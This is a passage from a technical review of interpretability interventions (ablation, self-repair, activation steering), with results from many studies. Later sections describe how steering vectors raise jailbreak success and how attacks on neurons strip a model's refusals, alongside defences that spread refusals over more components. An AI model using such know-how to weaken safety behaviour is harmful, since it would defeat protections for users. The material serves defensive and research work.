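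Another check is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which can't have learned the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for probes that detect whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT.

To show that a behaviour depends on certain components, researchers also need to test whether it survives without them. They have to remove components in combination, because when only one is removed, another may take over its role. Testing every combination is practical for a group of 12 neurons, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads alone, so researchers can usually test only a sample of the other routes the behaviour might take.

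## Why a well-located behaviour can resist intervention

A model can lose a component that contributes to an answer and still give the same answer. Sometimes the remaining components already contribute enough to produce it, which is called redundancy. In self-repair, later components change their outputs in response to the removal. Either can let a behaviour persist despite an intervention, even when researchers have correctly identified where the model produces it.

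### Redundancy and self-repair

GPT-2's backup name movers, described earlier, showed self-repair in one narrow task. In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair was common but usually partial, and it varied greatly between prompts, sometimes more than replacing the lost effect.

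Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a component can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then magnifies what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the effect to small sets of neurons that normally suppress the leading answer, but do so less once the ablation has weakened that answer.

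A small example shows how both effects work. Suppose a model is about to write a plus or a minus sign, and let the "lead" be the amount by which the logit for minus exceeds the logit for plus. Five layers, A to E, each add 2 to the lead, and the rest of the network subtracts 3.

| Change | Lead | Sign written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 3 = 7 | Minus |
| Remove A | 8 − 3 = 5 | Minus |
| Remove A, and B responds by writing 3.5 instead of 2 | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | Minus |
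| Remove A, B and C | 4 − 3 = 1 | Minus |
| Remove A, B, C and D | 2 − 3 = −1 | Plus |
| Subtract three times what A and B write | 7 − 12 = −5 | Plus |
| The same subtraction, if the rest of the network adds 9 | 19 − 12 = 7 | Minus |

After A is removed, the odds still favour minus by about 148 to 1. Removing any one of the five layers leaves the sign unchanged, although together they determine it. Pushing two of them in the opposite direction changes the sign only if the initial lead is small enough.

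### One wrong sign

Agarwal and colleagues studied mistakes caused by a single token. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was computing the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as a sum of four terms with alternating signs. It wrote a minus before the third term where a plus belonged, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83.

They collected such errors from five models on determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus method in which each step introduces a minus sign. They counted a case only if the model got the size of the number right and the sign wrong. They also collected correct signs from the same kinds of step. They then replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and read or altered the activations at that position.

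To find where in the network the sign is determined, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. They counted an error as late if the sign the model wrote had its largest lead over the other sign in the last quarter of the layers.

To change the sign, they built a direction $\hat{d}$ from the unembedding vector of minus less that of plus, scaled to length 1. At two late layers in each model, they subtracted a multiple of whatever the feed-forward block's output $o$ contributed along that direction:

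$$o \;\rightarrow\; o - \alpha\,(o \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the layer's contribution, and setting $\alpha = 3$ reverses it and doubles its size. The table shows how many wrongly written minus signs changed at $\alpha = 3$ in the held-out cases, which were not used to choose the direction.

| Model | Late errors: determinants | Late errors: calculus | Signs flipped: determinants | Signs flipped: calculus |
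|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 70% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 100% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 97% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 100% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

Of the five models, Phi-4 most consistently reaches its decision late, and the intervention affects it least. The intervention clearly works in the other four, though the 93% figure comes from only 14 cases. Across the discovery and held-out cases combined, a random direction of matched size flipped 1 sign in 923.

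Agarwal and colleagues made six predictions for each model in advance, with numerical thresholds. Of the 29 they scored, 23 came true, including the prediction that Phi would barely respond. They probably based that prediction on the discovery cases, where ablating Phi's located layers had already failed to weaken the wrong sign. It therefore tests whether the resistance carries over to new problems, not whether anyone could have foreseen it from the location. Two entries in the table were less clearly planned in advance, because the steering of Llama on determinants was exploratory and the appendices disagree about which Gemma layers the researchers had fixed beforehand.

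The late shares also leave out every error where the written sign led by less than 2 logits at the final layer, including 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. Counting all of Qwen's held-out determinant errors lowers its late share from 80% to 61%.

A more basic difficulty is that "well located" here refers to depth. The late share measures how late in the model the decision is made, not how many components are involved. In Phi, about 15 late MLP layers contribute nearly equally to the sign, so it is the least localised of the five by number of components. The study therefore shows that the depth of a decision is a poor predictor of whether anyone can change it. The study is weaker evidence about behaviours that depend on three or four components.

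### Many layers and no important head

The layers that push the sign are feed-forward. Agarwal and colleagues tested between 5 and 12 candidate heads in each model they searched, and ablating a single head never lowered the held-out lead by more than 0.45 logits or flipped a sign. Removing all the attention in Qwen's layer 77 flipped none of 147 errors. However, the search was limited because they chose the candidates by direct logit attribution, which overlooks heads that act through later layers. In Gemma, heads with almost no direct contribution still moved the lead on the calculus task, and removing at once all the candidate heads that favoured the wrong sign lowered it by 0.80 logits.

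Ablating single feed-forward layers had little effect outside Llama, but ablating five together had much more. In Qwen, ablating the strongest layer lowered the lead on determinant errors by 0.46 logits, and ablating all five lowered it by 2.52. In Llama, ablating the two strongest layers individually lowered it by 1.79 and 1.39, and ablating all five lowered it by 4.25.

Plain redundancy explains most of this, though Agarwal and colleagues interpret it as self-repair. If no layer compensated for another, the separate drops would add up to the joint drop. Llama's figures are consistent with that. In Qwen, the second-strongest layer lowered the lead by 0.42, so the five separate drops can total at most 2.14, only slightly below the joint drop.

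A head in Phi is a better candidate for self-repair. Head 33 in layer 36 contributed 2.89 logits directly to the wrong sign on determinants, more than any feed-forward layer in that model. Removing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and not at all when the researchers repeated the test. Something later in the network seems to have compensated, although direct logit attribution is only approximate.

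Phi also resisted much larger ablations. Removing its 15 highest-scoring layers lowered the lead by 1.34 logits. Removing the five located layers lowered it by 0.19 in the held-out cases, while removing five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. The sign therefore depended more on other layers than on those that write to it most directly.

Mistral shows the opposite combination. Ablating its five located layers lowered the lead on held-out determinant errors by only 0.32 logits, hardly more than ablating random layers did. But steering flipped a third of the wrong signs on that task and 70% of those on the other task.

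### What the steering moved

The intervention suppresses minus signs whether or not they are correct. On determinants, it broke 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs and none of its 72 correct plus signs. In Qwen, it broke 66 of 159 correct minus signs and none of 29 correct plus signs. In Mistral, it was not selective and also broke 42 of 53 correct plus signs.

This follows from how the researchers built the direction. The unembedding vectors of the two signs contain no information about which solutions were wrong, so subtracting their difference late in the network works much like a rule that lowers the score of minus. Building the direction this way also makes the comparison with random directions less impressive, since a random direction barely changes the relative scores of two particular tokens. To correct errors with this intervention, a developer would need a separate way to detect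 them.

Patching supports the same conclusion. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the activations in an error with average activations from correct solutions, they corrected almost no errors. The same layers write both right and wrong signs, and the layers they patched contained little that was specific to an error. The difference may arise earlier, when the model works out which sign the step requires.

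The tests also scored only the sign. When the model continued a solution on its own at high steering strengths, it often gave no readable final answer, so the flip rates don't measure how many problems the steered models would get right.

### Do amplifiers resist?

Agarwal and colleagues explain the differences in steerability partly by what the late layers do. A "stamp" pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model is writing, while an "amplifier" strengthens the sign already ahead. They conclude that subtraction works better against stamps than against amplifiers.

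The study's own results contradict the idea that amplifiers resist steering. Llama's layer 79 is the clearest amplifier in the study. When the model wrongly wrote a plus on the determinant task, the layer added 2.99 logits to the plus sign's lead, compared with 1.56 from Phi's layer 39. Yet steering flipped 35% of Llama's wrong minus signs on determinants and 81% on calculus in the pooled data, against 28% and 37% for Qwen, whose layers are the purest stamps. The formula also gives no reason for amplifiers to resist, since it subtracts a multiple of whatever the layer wrote, in either direction.

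The distinction between a minus stamp and an amplifier is more useful for predicting side effects. Reversing a minus stamp should leave a written plus alone or even strengthen it, while reversing an amplifier should weaken both signs. Among errors where the model had written a plus, steering flipped the sign in none of 104 cases in Qwen and in 29 of 68 in Llama.

The size of the lead explains Phi's resistance much better. If a layer $l$ contributes $w_l$ logits to the lead $m$, then steering the chosen layers leaves a lead of roughly

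$$m' \approx m - \alpha \sum_l w_l$$

and the sign flips only if this falls below zero. The table applies the formula to held-out determinant errors at $\alpha = 3$.

| | Phi-4 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits contributed by the two steered layers | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Fall in the lead expected from the formula | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Average fall measured | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Median lead before steering | 17.8 | 7.1 |
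| Signs flipped | 6 of 145 | 71 of 163 |

(Llama's median covers only errors with a lead of at least 2 logits, and the last row includes wrong plus signs as well as wrong minus signs.)

The steered layers contribute almost the same amount in the two models, and steering shifts the lead by a similar amount, but Phi starts with a much larger lead. The calculus results also fit this explanation. Llama's errors began with an average lead of 14.6 logits, and steering moved the wrong minus signs by 20.7, which was enough for 13 of 14. Phi's errors began with an average lead of 22.0, and steering moved them by 15.1, which was enough for 3 of 68.

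The lead does not fully explain the resistance. In an exploratory test, Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the intervention's strength to each of Phi's errors and still flipped only about half of them.

### A spread-out route that is easy to control

A behaviour that uses many components doesn't always resist intervention. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights to track a hidden state. The model receives a series of moves and outputs the state after each one. The task had two versions, based on different sets of eight states. In one version, D8, the moves correspond to rotations and reflections of a square. Part of the state depends on the order of the moves, so counting them isn't enough to determine it.

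The researchers changed that part of the state in the model's activations, at the token where the model had just written it, and left the text unchanged. If the model uses the activation as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the altered value. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so 80% of the time in the Q8 version and 91% in D8, against about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a particular answer.

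Shih and colleagues then traced how the altered value reached the next step. In Q8, 94% of the effect disappeared when they cut one attention link in layer 22, which runs from the token with the state to the position where the model predicts the next one. The edit nevertheless worked better in D8, where no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect and a set of four links accounted for only 69%.

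The edit likely works in both tasks because of where it acts. The state is held at one token, in one or two dimensions of the residual stream, before the model sends it onward, so changing it there changes what every later route carries. In Phi, by contrast, the intervention reached only two of about 15 layers that all contribute to the same output. It may therefore be more useful to look for a point before the information spreads than to count the components after it.

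Such a point may not exist in an ordinary model. The training here made the model write down each intermediate state, which gave it a natural place to store the value. When the model generated its own record instead of reading a correct one, the edit still worked in D8, but in Q8 its effect fell below the threshold the researchers had set for success.

Their second experiment used two tasks that models learn without special training. Qwen turned verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated from English to Spanish. They gave each model examples with the answers shuffled, and compared the activations with those from correctly matched examples. They replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with its value from the correct prompt. Doing this in one layer had less than 2% of the effect of doing it in that layer and all later ones. This may be because later layers can still read the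 misleading examples.

Steering worked, but only with very large vectors. In Qwen, the vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts and produced 54% of the effect of replacing all the layers. In Llama, they were 26 times as long and produced 82%. Vectors of natural size had little effect. These results show that a layer can respond to an unnaturally large vector even though the model's own activation there has almost no influence by itself. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose both settings for their strong steering effects.

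### Easy to read, hard to remove

Jain, Yost and Abdullah's *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar gap between information and influence in sycophancy. They had Gemma-2-9B respond to 948 social situations while playing a warm, a flattering or a conflict-avoidant character, and compared each with a neutral one. A language model that read only the replies identified the character 57.8% of the time, while probes on the residual stream identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

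The characters were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing the distinguishing directions there changed almost nothing. Removal had its largest effect at layer 22 for the warm character and layer 26 for the conflict-avoidant one, but these effects were only about 6% and 4%, respectively, of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

Adding the directions to a neutral run at layer 18 worked much better, at least for the flattering character, where it reproduced 98% of the shift in the output. The averages for the warm and conflict-avoidant characters were 86% and 40%, but the results varied so much between situations that these averages mean little. The directions were therefore nearly sufficient for flattery, but not necessary.

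Jain and colleagues also ablated 96 heads in six layers. Removing the top ten together produced 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a full layer, depending on the character. This comparison understates how much those heads matter to sycophancy, because zeroing a layer disrupts everything the layer does. The result still suggests that no small group of the tested heads accounts for most of the behaviour.

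Their data don't support their description of some of these heads as backups for one another. Removing heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together disturbed the warm character's output only about a quarter as much as the two separate effects combined, so removing both did less than removing at least one of them alone. If the heads were backups, removing both would have done more than the separate effects combined, as in the OR gate described earlier. The two heads more likely push the output in partly opposite directions, so that removing both cancels some of the disturbance.

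As described earlier, steering a few heads did reduce another kind of sycophancy, giving in to a user's objection. The two findings don't conflict, because Jain and colleagues measured changes in the next token after a role-playing prompt, not whether a model abandons a correct answer.

### Predicting what will respond

Before building an intervention, a developer would like to know whether the behaviour will resist it. Reading the behaviour accurately from the activations is a poor guide to that, as it was for the attention heads in *COMPASS*. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested this during training on six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia is an older open family with saved copies from many stages of training.

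At each of eight stages of training, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task, then tried to steer the model by adding a vector along the probe's direction. The probes were almost perfect in every model by step 1,000, the earliest stage tested, but the models' outputs took much longer to reflect the same information. In the largest model, the output scores separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance at first and fairly well only at the end. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It made answers worse in four, all early in training, and better in one.

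Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The results support the claim that they become readable, but give little evidence that they become causal. With 48 tests, one positive result of that size is about what chance would produce. The intervention was also deliberately weak. The basic edit added a vector of length 1 at one place. During training, the model's own activity along that direction grew by as much as 57 times, so the edit became relatively smaller. Where the basic edit failed, stronger settings also had no effect, but a push on the scale that Shih and colleagues needed might have worked.

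*Predictive Memory Localization* found that a small trial of the intervention is more informative. It built steering directions for 3,000 questions and predicted the results at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, partly from the model's response at 0.1. The table shows how well this worked in Qwen3-1.7B on 500 of the questions. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a case where the event happened above one where it didn't, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

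| Event predicted | Model's initial confidence and settings | Adding location | Adding the trial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen answer shifts | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| It shifts with no measured damage | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Answers to related questions suffer | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Two other small models gave similar results. "Location" here means measures such as how well a direction separates true from false statements at a given layer. It doesn't refer to a set of heads or neurons, so the comparison doesn't test the searches described in earlier sections.

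The interventions being predicted were weak. In the full study, the best directions shifted the chosen answer noticeably in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions. These shifts were in the relative probabilities of two fixed answers. When the models wrote freely, steering did not reliably correct wrong answers. The forecasts were most useful for deciding when not to intervene. A policy that could set the strength of an intervention or skip it skipped it in 39% to 45% of cases. Compared with always using the same strength, this policy reduced damage to related answers from 6.0% to 1.8% when the aim was to suppress an answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when the aim was to strengthen one.

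For a choice between two tokens, the effect of a trial intervention should be compared with the lead it has to overcome. In Phi, steering moved the lead on determinants by about 2.7 logits per unit of strength, but the median lead was 17.8 logits. At that rate, overcoming the median lead would take a strength of about 6.6, more than twice the highest that Agarwal and colleagues used in the main test. When they steered single layers of Phi at strengths of 5, 8 and 12, the most errors either layer flipped was 12 of 57, at a strength of 12.

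## What else changes when a few components are altered

Researchers usually find the components behind a behaviour with a narrow set of prompts, such as word problems or a user's objections. If a head also has other functions, those prompts may never reveal them. Almost any second benchmark will expose the universal heads described earlier, but a head with two or three unrelated functions is easier to overlook. Zeroing that head removes all of its functions.

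### Heads with several functions

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying what an attention head does on ordinary text. The tool shows the passages where a head is most active and the tokens it attends to there. The team, at Anthropic, used it to re-examine two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024. Earlier work had tied each head to a single task.

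One early attention head helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connects the two tokens that make up years from 1000 to 1999 ("1" and "776" for 1776) and the pieces of long words ("interpret" and "ability" for "interpretability").

Luger and colleagues first noticed these behaviours in the attention patterns. They then plotted the head's internal vectors for the token pairs that gave the largest output, using the few directions in which the vectors varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters. The team is therefore fairly confident that the head has several functions, but they treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, since vectors can differ in ways that don't affect where a head attends. A more direct test would split the head into three and check that together they reproduce the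 original. The team also tested the behaviour with years by varying the year in a fixed prompt and found, unexpectedly, that the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

The other head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained such a question. Its vectors formed one continuous cloud, so the team broke individual attention scores down into pairs of learned features. In a multiple-choice question, a feature active when the model is about to answer matched a feature marking the correct option. Other features matched in a sentiment classifier and a dialogue, and each time the head copied the content it attended to. The head's weights also map the "correct answer" feature close to features that mark relevant content in other settings. The team's best guess is that the head generally helps the model repeat earlier content, but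 they checked only a handful of examples.

Zeroing this head to change how a model answers exam questions would therefore probably affect other text too. The size of that effect is unknown, because these case studies examine what the heads attend to and copy, not what happens without them.

Clean results on constructed prompts can also mislead. The team wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, another head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to find, and some of the head's strongest examples weren't about places. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which makes such checks easier.

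Unlike a neuron, which always writes the same vector, an attention head can write unrelated information in different directions, which later layers can read separately. Steering a head along one direction might therefore preserve functions that zeroing the whole head would destroy.

### Gains followed by collapse

Switching off heads can improve a model, but the gain may depend on a narrow test. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied three StarCoder2 models, which complete computer code. They grouped each head's attention patterns into types and trained a classifier to predict from those types whether the model's next token would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

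They then ranked the heads by their influence on the classifier and zeroed between 1 and 800 of them. They tested each setting on 1,000 predictions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. The net gain is the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers lost. The best net gain was 271 out of 2,000, or 13.6%, for the largest model on predicting the ends of lines in Java code. The best net gain on completing text strings was 112, or 5.6%.

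Zeroing more heads eventually turned every right prediction wrong and corrected no errors. Zeroing the same number of random heads reduced accuracy only gradually. The table shows roughly how many heads it took to cause the collapse.

| Model and task | Heads most associated with right predictions | Heads most associated with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B (720 heads), text strings | 200 | 100 |
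| 3B, ends of lines | 400 | 200 |
| 7B (1,152 heads), text strings | 200 | 200 |
| 7B, ends of lines | 400 | 400 |

These are large shares, from 14% to 56% of each model's heads. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits, and that the collapse happens when the last working circuit fails. They say this needs more research.

The 13.6% gain might not carry over to normal use, because half of the test predictions were errors. Suppose the gain of 271 correct predictions came from correcting 371 errors and losing 100 right answers. In a model that is right 80% of the time, the same rates would correct 74 errors per 1,000 predictions and lose 80 right answers, a slight net loss. In the best-performing task, the right answer was also always the end of a line, so an intervention that only made the model more likely to end lines would count as an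 improvement.

Zeroing heads at either end of the ranking, including those most associated with correct predictions, could raise accuracy. The ranking therefore picked out influential heads, but didn't show whether their influence was good or bad.

### Reasoning heads that do other work

A comparison task can show whether ablating attention heads affects only the behaviour they were selected for. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) selected heads that support step-by-step reasoning. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 0%, while zeroing random heads lowered it to 37.5%. When the model had only an equation to solve, zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy to between 6% and 19%, compared with 34% for random heads, so the selected heads are not specific to written-out reasoning.

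How much a model's other abilities suffer also depends on the model. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified heads for three parts of logical reasoning. Removing the heads for any one part affected scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, about as little as removing random heads did in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, but it did more harm than removing random heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing all three groups reduced reasoning performance on the study's own problems to nearly zero in every model.

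Removing some heads that look important for reasoning has little effect on a model's accuracy. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of a model's reasoning. Ablating 128 of the model's 1,920 heads made no significant difference to its accuracy on mathematics problems, whether they were receiver heads or random ones. With 512 ablated, more than a quarter of the total, accuracy was 28% for receiver heads and 37% for random ones.

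Altering a few heads can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on a similar one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zeroed about 5 to 10 heads in Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning mode off. Scores rose on two high-school mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 (30.0% to 36.6%) and AIME 2025 (13.3% to 20.0%), but fell on a third, AMC (67.4% to 61.4%). Each AIME has 30 problems, so each rise means two more right answers. Halving the heads' output, rather than zeroing it, lowered the AIME 2024 score to 20.0%, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

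### Side effects of steering

The broadest measurements of side effects come from steering the residual stream, so they don't show how often steering a few heads would cause side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, taking the initiative and admitting uncertainty, in three models. They steered each of the 47 to 52 behaviours that responded reliably, using only strengths that left the text intact, and had another model rate the answers on all 67.

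Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse.

The effects often ran in only one direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector a developer uses. Comparing vectors this way explained at most 23% of the variation. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector would change as it passed through later layers. This method doesn't require steering the model, and it correctly predicted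 whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the major side effects they flagged.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to change refusals, hallucination or bias, and measured unintended changes on 18 datasets. With $y_d$ as the original score on dataset $d$ and $P$ as the set of datasets that the steering did not target, they define

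$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring the changes treats rises and falls alike and gives large changes more weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth moves by 0.4, the root-mean-square change is 0.2, twice the average change of 0.1.

Measures of social behaviour, such as flattering the user or needlessly prolonging a conversation, worsened by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These large changes occurred in Siu and colleagues' standard setup, even though they had already discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

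### Which tests notice the damage

Testing a steered model with plain harmful requests reveals less of the damage than testing it with jailbreaks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits that had no explicit connection with refusing harmful requests. On plain requests, the share of harmful answers typically moved by less than 15 percentage points. When simple jailbreaks were added, steering towards certain traits often raised that share by more than 30 points, while steering towards some others lowered it. In five of the six models, a steering vector's overlap with the direction associated with refusal predicted the shift well. Ong and colleagues found no link between this overlap and refusals, although both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so a developer can't rely on the overlap as a safety check.

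General knowledge tests can also reveal damage, though a stable score is only weak evidence that a change is safe. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The method was meant to change activations only on the dishonest side of a boundary, but activations from neutral text also fell on that side. Steering the same model towards compassion did little harm.

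Some faults appear only in longer outputs, as the loss of coherence under persona steering showed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested steering in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. With a standard steering vector, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the chosen concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the study's own method, the share fell from 93% to 80%. Some decline may be normal in long conversations, since the share also fell with a written instruction, from 91% to 71%. The researchers had tuned every steering method on the first turn alone, and most evaluations test only that turn.

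### Spreading refusals over more components

If a model's safety behaviour depends on only a few components, anyone who has the weights can also weaken that behaviour by altering those components. Several groups have tried to prevent this by training models to refuse harmful requests even when some components are switched off.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off a random half of the heads at each step of safety training, so the model couldn't depend on any particular few. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to neurons, called distributed safety alignment (DSA). It keeps the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusals switched off throughout training, along with a random 15% of the rest.

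Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, instead update their selection of neurons every 200 training steps, because refusals may come to depend on a new small set. An attack on the trained model's neurons succeeded 29% of the time when they fixed the selection in advance and 4% when they kept updating it.

The table shows results before and after each defence. For head dropout, it gives the jailbreak that worked best against the defended model.

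| Defence and model | Target of attack | Harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head dropout, Llama-3-8B | Prompt | 100% → 1% | 75.7% → 75.7% |
| Head dropout, Qwen2-7B | Prompt | 100% → 21% | 73.2% → 73.0% |
| DSA, Llama-3.2-3B | Neurons | 56% → 2% | 71.3% → 73.5% |
| DSA, Qwen2.5-7B | Neurons | 89% → 3% | 73.6% → 80.7% |
| NeuronGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 89% → 4% | 65% → 62% |
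| NeuronGuard, Qwen2.5-7B | Neurons | 83% → 2% | 65% → 58% |

(NeuronGuard's figures for harmful answers come from models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and its accuracy figures from models fine-tuned on GSM8K.)

The side effects are mostly small. Head dropout lowered some benchmark scores by one to three points. With it, Llama-2 refused 81% of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 79%, while the other three models refused the same share or slightly fewer. DSA retrains about three-quarters of the model's weights, which took 15 minutes, and the retrained model takes no more computation to run. NeuronGuard caused the largest loss in the table, lowering Qwen's mathematics score by seven points.

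Much of the benefit may come from extra safety training rather than from spreading refusals out. The strongest neuron attack produced 279 harmful answers out of 313 from the original Qwen2.5-7B. When Xie and colleagues trained the model without switching any neurons off, or with only one of their two kinds of switching, the attack produced 21 to 38. Their full method reduced this to 9. The head-dropout figures compare trained models with the originals, so they don't separate the effect of extra training from the effect of spreading refusals out.

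An attack that doesn't depend on finding particular neurons still got harmful answers from the DSA-trained Qwen2.5-7B on 289 of 313 requests, but on only 17 from the DSA-trained Llama-3.2-3B. If the defence does stop refusals from depending on a few components, developers are also less likely to be able to correct a model that refuses too much by adjusting a few components.

### When an intervention counts as specific

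Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three conditions. They test these conditions by steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests and, separately, to follow a supplied text when it contradicts what the model has learned.

| What must stay the same | Test when reducing needless refusals | Test when making the model follow a text |
|---|---|---|
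| General abilities | Fluency, MMLU, GSM8K | Fluency, MMLU, GSM8K |
| Closely related behaviour | Refuses harmful requests | Answers correctly from memory when given no text |
| The related behaviour under pressure | Refuses harmful requests despite jailbreaks | Ignores irrelevant or misleading text |

They tried five steering methods on models with up to eight billion weights. Steering achieved its aim in both cases and largely met the first two conditions, but consistently failed the third. Models steered to refuse less became easier to jailbreak, even when the method explicitly protected refusals of harmful requests. Models steered to follow a text were more easily misled when the text was bad. This is similar to the hallucination neurons, which also controlled compliance.

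Few earlier studies could have detected this. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 methods and benchmarks. Eight included a test of fluency or general performance, two included at least a partial test of related behaviour, and none tested related behaviour under pressure.

When an intervention on a few components is strong enough to produce the intended change, its side effects must also be no larger than those of altering the same number of random components. The test text must include passages where the chosen components are normally most active, since removing them should do the most harm there. For the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, that means text full of dates and long words, which a developer who found the head by studying line breaks would have no reason to include.

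## How targeted intervention compares with prompting and fine-tuning

A targeted intervention may not be worth using even if it changes a behaviour with few side effects, because a sentence in the prompt might have the same effect. To be practical, it has to work at least as well as prompting or fine-tuning without using too many resources. It also requires access to the model's weights or activations, which most customers of a closed model don't have. The effect has to hold on new prompts and after the developer updates the model.

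Most studies that compare steering directly with prompting add vectors to the whole residual stream rather than changing a few heads or neurons. Their results are still useful for judging targeted intervention, because steering a few heads has sometimes worked better than steering the residual stream, and the output vectors of neurons steer about as well as trained vectors.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the writing test that Ernst and colleagues and most later comparisons use. The model has to work an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an ordinary request. The concepts come from a public list of descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. There are 500 concepts per layer, for layers 10 and 20 of Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma-2 model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-weight one.

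For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 72 replies that contain it and 72 that don't. For the prompting baseline, the researchers had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then placed that instruction before the request.

Each method then answered ten new requests per concept. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five of the requests and scored it on the other five. A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

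$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero because it ignores the request. The table shows the average scores for the main methods.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations in four layers) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
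| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one supervised vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
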